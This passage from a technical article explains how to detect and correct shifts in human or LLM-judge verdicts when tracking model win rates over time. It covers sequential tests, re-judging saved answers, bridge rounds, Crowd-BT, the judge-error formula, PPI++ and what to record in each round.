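Li's method works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. If the claim is true, the bettor can't make money on average. A bettor who starts with $1 and can never go into debt then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. On HelpSteer2, Li runs ten such series, one for each direction of change in each of five qualities, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100 times its starting stake. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, even if the team checks after every item.

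A developer who knows the number of rounds in advance can more simply divide the 5% among them. For twelve rounds, each test would use a limit of about 0.4%. Detecting a 5-point shift with the same power would take about 1,630 saved pairs instead of 930.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang designed a shorter check to run just before a new LLM judge goes into use. It takes about 200 calls to the judges and uses the same 48 research proposals as their detailed test. The check covers resolution, order and origin, in that sequence.

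| Question | Warning sign | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new judge still distinguish between items? | More than half the items get the same score, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the judge |
| Has the ranking changed? | The two versions agree on the ranking less than either version agrees with itself on a repeat run | Score the old items again or keep the old judge |
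| Have scores moved up or down together? | More than 10% of items cross the acceptance threshold | Adjust the scores |

The order matters because the average score can look normal even when the judge has stopped working. Mistral Small 3.2, which gave almost every proposal the same score, would appear only somewhat more lenient than its predecessor if we looked only at the average. The first question also needs both warning signs. Mistral's near-identical scores clearly triggered one, but its scores for sound and flawed proposals differed by 0.24 standard deviations, so close to the limit that other random selections from the same proposals would have triggered the other warning only about half the time.

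Zhang and Yang settled the limits after seeing results from the three open-weight upgrades, so success on those upgrades is weak evidence. They then applied the same limits to two upgrades of commercial judges. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit found that the newer judge still distinguished good proposals from bad but was stricter, and a larger set of proposals confirmed this. The audit gave a similar result for the DeepSeek upgrade, except that the newer judge was more lenient, but Zhang and Yang did not check this on a larger set.

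The audit can be small because it is meant to detect large failures in a judge's scores. For a judge that chooses between two answers, a developer could check whether it now mostly declares ties or picks the answer shown first, whether the old and new judges disagree with each other more than one judge disagrees with itself, and whether the changed verdicts favour one model. Two hundred calls could be enough for the first check and perhaps the second, but they are far too few to detect a two-point shift in a win rate.

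### How fixed items can mislead

Raters who recognise a saved pair and remember their earlier verdict may repeat it to be consistent, which would hide a change in taste. Assigning saved pairs to raters who have not seen them avoids this, unless the raters discuss the pairs with one another. Raters who suspect a hidden check may also take more care than usual.

LLM judges can recognise items from their training data. Zhang and Yang asked judges to identify the proposals and checked the titles they gave. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%. The gap between the two versions' scores was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals. These proposals were also older and had better reviews, so recognition may not be the cause. Keeping the saved pairs private reduces the risk, but a developer who sends them to a commercial judge has to trust its provider not to train on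 them.

Saved pairs can also become too easy. As models improve, the close contests are between answers that an old set doesn't contain. If most of the set's pairs have an obvious winner, its win rates will barely move when the judging changes. Suppose new raters like long answers slightly more, which adds 0.2 to the longer answer's advantage on the Bradley–Terry scale. A longer answer that used to win 50% of the time now wins 55%, but one that used to win 95% now wins 95.9%. Win rates on the old set would move by less than one point, while the current models' win rates would move by five.

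Replacing the old pairs restores sensitivity but interrupts the series. Zwick and colleagues advised NAEP to use new questions for long-term trends only after the questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments. A developer can likewise add new pairs each round and rely on them only once raters have judged them twice. Li recommends refreshing human labels from time to time, because people's standards can change. If users now expect sources in every answer, a judge that penalises answers without them will seem to have drifted from the old labels, although it may match current users better.

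An unrepresentative set can overstate or understate a shift. Zhang and Yang's 48 proposals included far more clearly sound and clearly flawed ones than a normal selection would. Gemma 4's shift towards strictness was 0.30 standard deviations on those 48 but 0.11 on the larger set, while GPT-5.5's shift was 0.45 on the 48 and 0.73 on the larger set. To estimate the size of a shift, not just detect it, a developer should choose pairs that match the prompts and models in current rounds.

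Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, as Gemma 4's partly did between weak and strong proposals. In preference ratings, if every model is compared with every other, the average win rate over all models is always 50%, because each win for one model is a loss for another. This average therefore can't reveal a change in judging. The developer has to calculate the shift for each model, and preferably also for each type of prompt, though each group then needs enough pairs. Li's calibration set has the same weakness because it combines all topics, so a change that affected only the judging of questions about code could go unnoticed for a long time.

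Agreed labels also carry the biases of the people who agreed on them. If a panel likes long answers, its labels will make a judge with the same preference look accurate. If the panel overlooks factual errors, a new judge that catches them will seem less accurate. Discussion can make this worse by turning a three-to-two split into a single label that looks certain. Keeping the panel's individual votes lets the developer separate pairs that have a clear answer from those that depend on taste. A second panel with a different background would show how many labels depend on who was on the panel.

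### Choosing the reference model

The choice of reference model is a separate problem, because it affects how informative each verdict is about the models even when the judging stays the same. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the reference on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. They had five LLM judges compare every pair of models, about 866,000 comparisons in total, so that they could compare the ranking from each single reference with the ranking from all pairs.

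The strongest and weakest models made poor references. When DeepSeek-V3 judged every model against Gemma 3 27B, which was near the middle, only 5 of the 231 pairs of models came out in a different order from the full ranking. With o3, the strongest model, as the reference, 21 pairs did. Using o3 also produced the ranking that agreed least with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the best reference. Across the study, the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

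On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. Those comparisons cost as much as the rest but gave no information about which of the losing models was better. When each model was compared with o3, two models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts on average, compared with 61% when the reference was o3-mini, the most informative one.

These shares determine how many prompts a test needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test (for a difference in one direction only) needs 617 such prompts to detect this with 80% power. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the reference and about 1,370 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard contains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a middling reference for leaderboards, and direct comparisons when there are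 only two or three models or when one is a natural baseline.

A middling reference also has drawbacks for tracking a win-rate trend. Win rates near 50% are the most sensitive to improvements in the model, but also to changes in the raters' taste, so the developer needs anchor comparisons more. And as models improve, a reference that is in the middle of the field today will fall near the bottom, and nearly every new model will beat it on nearly every prompt. A slightly stronger reference would remain useful for longer, but comparisons in the first few rounds would be less informative.

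## Repairing a broken trend

The most reliable way to repair a win-rate trend after a change in judging is to have the new raters judge the old model's saved answers. Statistical corrections are sometimes cheaper, but they assume how the old and new raters differ instead of measuring it.

### Re-judging old answers

Suppose the old raters preferred the old checkpoint to the reference model 55% of the time, and the new raters prefer the new checkpoint 61% of the time. The trend shows a gain of 6 points. The developer then sends the new raters the old checkpoint's saved answers, paired with the same reference answers, and they prefer the old checkpoint 59% of the time.

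| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Old raters | 55% | not judged |
| New raters | 59% | 61% |

The comparable gain is 61 − 59 = 2 points, not 6. The 55% still correctly records what the old raters preferred, but the developer should not subtract it from any of the new raters' results.

Even the 2 points may be due to chance. If the new raters made 1,000 comparisons for the new checkpoint and 500 for the old one, and we treat them all as independent, the margin of error is

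1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39/1,000 + 0.59 × 0.41/500) ≈ 5.3 points

The interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, so the developer has not shown a gain. Dividing the 1,500 comparisons equally between the two checkpoints would reduce the margin only to 5.0 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, the developer would need about 9,400 comparisons for each checkpoint. If both checkpoints answered the same prompts and received different verdicts on 30% of them, about 5,900 prompts would be enough.

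The developer can't add the 4-point shift measured on one checkpoint to the win rates of all the earlier ones, because the gap between two groups of raters can differ from model to model, as it did in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary imitation. If people do the judging and the series is long, the developer might have them re-judge only the first checkpoint, the last one before the change and any that led to an important decision. An LLM judge is fast enough to re-judge every checkpoint.

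### A bridge round

Re-judging shows how the new raters judge both checkpoints, but not how the old raters would have judged the new one. In a bridge round, both groups of raters judge both checkpoints' answers during the same period, which gives a result for every combination of rater group and checkpoint. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
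| New raters | 59% | 61% | +2 points |
| Old raters, case 1 | 55% | 57% | +2 points |
| Old raters, case 2 | 55% | 52% | −3 points |

In case 1, both checkpoints' win rates are 4 points higher with the new raters than with the old ones, so both groups show the same 2-point gain between checkpoints. The developer can report that gain without specifying which group measured it. It could also continue the old series by subtracting 4 points from the new raters' results, as long as later models resemble these two.

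In case 2, the old checkpoint's win rate is 4 points higher with the new raters, and the new checkpoint's is 9 points higher. The new raters rate the new checkpoint slightly higher than the old one, while the old raters rate it lower. Both groups may be judging carefully. For example, the new checkpoint might write longer answers with more factual errors, and only the old raters notice the errors. No correction can produce a single gain that is right for both groups, so the developer should publish both figures and read the answers on which the groups disagree. It then has to decide which raters better represent the people the model is for.

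A disagreement like this is harder to establish than a gain. With 1,000 independent comparisons in each of the four combinations, the margin of error is about 4.3 points for each group's gain and 6.1 points for the difference between the gains, so the 5-point disagreement in case 2 could be due to chance. Reducing the 6.1-point margin to 3 points would take about 4,100 comparisons per combination.

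The old raters should also judge the old checkpoint again, even though their earlier verdicts are on file. If they now prefer it 58% of the time instead of 55%, most of the shift happened before the new raters arrived, perhaps because the guidelines changed.

A bridge round needs planning because it is possible only while both the old and new raters are available. A developer that changes vendors needs the two contracts to overlap by at least one round. A developer that uses an LLM judge needs to finish the bridge round before the provider withdraws the old version. If it can't, it can still re-judge the old answers with the new judge.

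### Reweighting to a fixed mix of raters

If the change was only in the mix of raters, the developer may be able to correct it without new verdicts. It calculates a separate win rate for each group and combines them in the same proportions every round. In the earlier example, the share of crowd workers rose from 30% to 80%, and the total rose from 52.2% to 57.0%. In the second round, 60% of crowd workers' verdicts and 45% of experts' verdicts favoured the new model. With the original mix, the total is

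0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%

The apparent gain of 4.8 points becomes a loss of 2.7.

Reweighting makes the win rate less precise. Experts supply only 20% of the verdicts in the second round but receive 70% of the weight, so each expert verdict counts about nine times as much as a crowd worker's. A thousand verdicts weighted this way are about as informative as 390 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error grows from about 3 points to 5. If the second round included no experts, no weighting could recover their opinion.

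The correction also works only if each group judges as it did in the first round and the groups account for every difference between raters that affects their verdicts. Sorting raters by country and degree may not be enough, just as adjusting for demographics alone was not enough in the Xbox polling study.

### Models with a term for each rater

Instead of sorting raters into groups, a developer can estimate something about each rater while it estimates the models' strengths. The many-facet Rasch model, from educational testing, does this for scores. In its simplest form, the log-odds that an answer passes are

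ability − difficulty − severity

where ability belongs to the model, difficulty to the prompt and severity to the rater. A harsh rater's low scores then count less against the models that rater happened to receive. To estimate severity, the raters need some answers in common, or a chain of shared answers that connects them. If the old raters scored only the old checkpoint and the new raters only the new one, a harsher group and a worse model would fit the scores equally well.

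This model helps when different people score the two sides of a comparison. In an ordinary head-to-head comparison, the same rater judges both sides, so the rater's severity cancels out and there is nothing to correct.

For head-to-head verdicts, a developer needs a term that affects the choice between answers. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes Crowd-BT, an extension of Bradley–Terry by Chen and colleagues that gives each worker a quality η between 0 and 1. If π is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, the worker chooses A with probability

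ηπ + (1 − η)(1 − π)

In Crowd-BT, a worker with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses the probabilities. If 20% of a rater's verdicts are random, as in the coin model of Liu and colleagues, η is 0.9, and Crowd-BT corrects an observed win rate of 66% to 70%.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) also tests models that treat weak raters differently, by multiplying the difference between two items by a precision term for each rater. A rater with low precision is almost guessing when the items are close but usually gets an obvious comparison right. In Crowd-BT, a rater with η = 0.9 picks the worse answer 10% of the time even when the difference is enormous, so the model describes careless clicking better than limited expertise.

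Neither kind of model can correct a trend if each round has its own raters and compares one checkpoint with one reference model. The raters have to overlap, either on the same answers or across a wider set of models, before the less consistent ones can be identified. The estimates can also become extreme when there are few comparisons. Crowd-BT limits this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by an imaginary perfect rater, which pulls the scores towards the middle.

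A rater-quality term also treats differences in taste as differences in reliability. If most raters like long answers, the few who prefer short, accurate ones will receive less weight because they disagree with the majority. The ranking would then look more certain but reflect those few raters' preferences less, even though they may be the experts.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses Crowd-BT for GDPval-AA v2.1, with annotator quality fitted on past judgments. The test at first spreads comparisons evenly across tasks, judges and opponents, which provides the necessary overlap. If each judge has its own quality term, the fit can allow for a less consistent judge. A single term for the whole panel would only stretch the scale. For example, a shared quality of 0.9 would widen a 29-point gap between two models to about 36 points. The gap between Claude Fable 5.1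 and Claude Opus 5 grew from 29 to 37 points when v2.1 replaced v2, so the new formula might explain that change just as well as chance does. In either case, a new judge has no past judgments from which to estimate its quality.

### The judge-error formula

When an LLM judge replaces people, the developer can estimate how often the judge gets each kind of comparison wrong and then reverse the effect. Let r be the judge's accuracy when the model's answer is truly better, and s its accuracy when the answer is truly worse. If the true win rate is p and there are no ties, the judge reports

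q = pr + (1 − p)(1 − s)

The first part is the wins that the judge recognises, and the second is the losses it mistakes for wins. Solving for p gives

p = (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to LLM judges. Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For preferences, the formula treats the verdicts of a chosen group of people as the truth, so the correction restores an old series of human win rates only if the people who label the calibration set judge like the original raters.

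| Judge | r | s | Reported when the true rate is 66.7% | Reported when the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| C | 90% | 70% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Replacing judge A with judge B lowers the stronger model's win rate by 3.3 points, although neither judge favours either side. When the models are evenly matched, judge C is right as often as judge A, but its errors more often favour the model, which adds 10 points to the win rate. With the correct r and s for each judge, the formula recovers the true win rates of 66.7% and 50% in every row.

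The developer has to estimate r and s from pairs that people have also judged, and dividing by r + s − 1 magnifies any error. Suppose judge A gives a win rate of 60% on 1,000 comparisons, and people have labelled 200 other pairs, 100 as wins and 100 as losses. The corrected win rate is 66.7%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If the same people had judged 200 comparisons from the new round instead, their labels alone would have given a margin of about 6.5 points.

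Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the human labels directly. Even with unlimited LLM verdicts, if the model's win rate is near 50%, a judge with equal r and s has to be right more than about 85% of the time to meet their condition. None of the seven judges they tested met it on Chatbot Arena votes, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where people's verdicts were easier for the judge to match.

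Lee and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, correcting its verdicts with a tenth of the human votes. The correction reduced the average error for all six. The corrected estimates had 95% intervals that contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 points wide on average. The correction removes much of the judge's bias, but the intervals are too wide to show whether a new checkpoint improved by two points.

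### Correcting many LLM verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference makes more efficient use of human labels from the current round. An LLM judges every comparison, people also judge a random sample, and the developer adds the average difference between them to the LLM's total. Suppose an LLM prefers the model in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. On a random 500 of these, people prefer it 55% of the time and the LLM 60%. The corrected win rate is

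62% + (55% − 60%) = 57%

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human result and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the LLM's two totals:

human sample + λ × (LLM on all comparisons − LLM on the sample)

This gives 57% again with λ = 1, 56.2% with λ = 0.6, and 55% with λ = 0, where the LLM's judgments have no effect. The developer chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and the best value falls towards zero as the judge gets worse. A poor judge therefore has little effect on this estimate, but it can make the one from the judge-error formula extremely unstable. According to Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ the more efficient of the two methods.

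An ordinary judge still only modestly reduces the number of human verdicts needed. For a model with a win rate near 50%, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both wins and losses makes 500 human verdicts about as informative as 780 without the judge. A judge that is right 70% of the time makes them about as informative as 595.

The two methods also differ in which labels a developer can reuse. Prediction-powered inference requires the average gap between people and the LLM to be the same in the labelled sample as in the whole round. Suppose a developer reuses an old calibration set on which the model truly wins half the comparisons. Judge A also reports 50% there, so the measured gap is zero. If a new checkpoint truly wins 66.7%, judge A reports 60%, and prediction-powered inference also estimates 60% because it applies no correction. The judge-error formula recovers 66.7% because it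 requires only r and s to stay the same, even if the share of true wins changes.

Both corrections have to be recalculated when the judge changes because, as Li points out, corrections of this kind treat the judge's errors as fixed. The developer can run the new judge on the same labelled pairs, without having people label them again, and calculate a new correction from its verdicts.

### Error rates that differ between models

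A judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose two models each truly win 50% against the reference, but one writes long answers, the other writes short ones, and the judge favors longer answers.

| Model | r | s | Judge reports | Corrected with r = s = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 90% | 70% | 60% | 66.7% |
| Short answers | 70% | 90% | 40% | 33.3% |

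The true gap is zero and the raw gap is 20 points. A correction that uses the judge's average accuracy for both models increases the gap to 33 points. The same thing could happen in a trend if the developer reuses the old checkpoint's error rates for a new checkpoint that writes longer answers.

Fiedler found an error of this kind in real data. Two LLM judges judged the correctness of answers to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma 3 12B over Qwen 2.5 7B when Mistral Large was the judge.

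| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Judge-error formula, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Judge-error formula, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was ahead, but the raw verdicts showed it well behind, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate excluded zero, so the wrong result would have looked reliable. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was ahead. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead by about 10 points.

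The judge's accuracy explains much of the problem. The quantity r + s − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends measuring it separately for each model before using a shared correction. A clear difference between models is a reason not to share error rates, but sharing them can mislead even when no clear difference is found. In mathematics, the measured difference was compatible with zero, and the shared correction still turned a near-tie into an apparent lead for Qwen.

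These experiments measured correctness rather than preference, but the same formula describes both. They weaken the case for reusing old labels, which is the formula's main advantage, because a developer needs some human labels on each new checkpoint to find out whether reuse is safe.

### Changed rankings and lost resolution

A correction to the average also can't undo changes in which answers the judge prefers. If an old judge scored two answers equally and a new judge doesn't, the old scores can't show which one the new judge will prefer. Zhang and Yang tried to convert old judges' scores into new judges' scores with a linear formula. After the Qwen upgrade, a formula fitted on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically explained 76% to 81% of the average shift. After the Gemma upgrade, formulas fitted on 80 proposals explained less than two-thirds of the average shift in 77% of trials.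 Gemma 4's scores shifted in opposite directions on weak and strong proposals, which a single severity term can't represent.

The conversion did little for individual proposals in either case. Even when Zhang and Yang fitted it on the whole larger set, it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much each proposal's score changed. A conversion may therefore correct a published average and still be wrong about a particular model.

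Re-judging part of the old material can work better than converting the old scores. Zhang and Yang tested ways to predict which proposals the new Qwen version would place in its top 30%, and measured the overlap on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The old scores reached 0.78 and converted scores 0.83. When the new judge scored 80 to 150 proposals and a statistical model predicted the rest, the overlap rose to between 0.90 and 0.94.

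If a judge has lost resolution, as Mistral Small 3.2 had, no formula can recover the distinctions missing from its scores. The judge-error formula fails in the same way when a judge is close to guessing. At r = s = 55%, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the reported win rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one.

### Errors that accumulate over several changes

A developer that changes raters every year may link each new group to the previous one and add up the shifts. Each link has its own sampling error. If a new group re-judges 930 saved pairs and 30% of the verdicts change, that link has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the total's margin of error grows with the square root of the number of links. A bias that repeats in the same direction grows in proportion to the number of links. This can happen if the saved answers are easier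 than current ones.

| Links | Margin from sampling error | Total from a repeated bias of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.5 points | 1 point |
| 2 | ±5.0 points | 2 points |
| 4 | ±7.0 points | 4 points |
| 8 | ±10.0 points | 8 points |

After four changes, a corrected trend could contain a false gain larger than most real ones. The developer can avoid chaining corrections by having each new group of raters judge the first checkpoint's answers as well as the latest ones. A single group then compares the first and latest checkpoints, however many groups came in between. This method works until the old answers become too easy to beat.

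### When to start a new series

If the saved answers are missing and no old raters remain, the developer cannot measure the shift and should begin a new series. A new series is also needed if a bridge round shows that the old and new raters disagree about the gain, or if the correction's margin of error is larger than the gains the trend is meant to detect. For example, a correction of 4 points with a margin of error of 7 points is too uncertain to be useful, because most releases improve the win rate by less than 7 points.

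Starting a new series is also clearer when several parts of the evaluation change together. Artificial Analysis did so for its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work. Version 1.1 introduced new data, a panel of three judges, a check for invented facts and a different headline measure, and Artificial Analysis states that its scores are not comparable with those from version 1.0. A developer could in principle bridge each of these changes, but the old headline measure no longer reflects the test's purpose.

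When starting a new series, the developer can re-judge saved answers from earlier checkpoints under the new rating setup and start the new line with those results. The chart should leave a gap between the old and new lines and show both values for any checkpoint that appears on both. In the first example, the old checkpoint would appear at 55% on the old line and 59% on the new one, followed by the new checkpoint at 61%. Readers would then see that changing the raters added 4 points and changing the model added 2.

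If the new judging is worse than the old, the developer should return to the old raters or find others, because even a consistent series of win rates is useless if the raters can't tell good answers from bad.

### What to record in each round

Most of these repairs depend on information that is cheap to save during a round and impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

| Record | What to keep | What it allows later |
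|---|---|---|
| Material | The prompt, both answers exactly as shown, and any files | Re-judging and bridge rounds |
| Verdicts | Every individual verdict, with ties, answer order and time spent | A different rule for ties, and checks for haste or a preference for the first answer |
| Raters | A permanent anonymous code, vendor, relevant expertise and start date | Reweighting, rater terms and realistic margins of error |
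| Protocol | Dated copies of the guidelines and form, the time limit and the permitted sources | Finding out what changed between rounds |
| LLM judge | The exact version, prompt, settings, raw replies and number of unreadable replies | Running the same judge again, or explaining why its verdicts changed |
| Calculation | The code, the rule for ties and the fixed point of any rating scale | Recalculating old results under a new rule |
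| Correction | The uncorrected win rate, the size of the correction and the source of the human labels | Replacing the correction if it proves wrong |

Each rater should keep the same code from one round to the next. If a vendor issues new codes each round, the developer can't tell whether the same people returned, and a rater model will count one person as several.

For results from LLM judges, Fiedler recommends stating whether a figure is raw or corrected, whether models share calibration labels, and which sources of random variation the confidence interval covers. Reports should also give r, s and r + s − 1 and, when comparing two models, the difference between them. Zhang and Yang published all 14,882 replies from their judges, with the model versions and random seeds. They also took digital fingerprints of the prompts, settings and analysis code before each stage. A fingerprint changes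 if anyone alters a single character, so a developer who stores one with each round can later check that the judge's instructions were the same.
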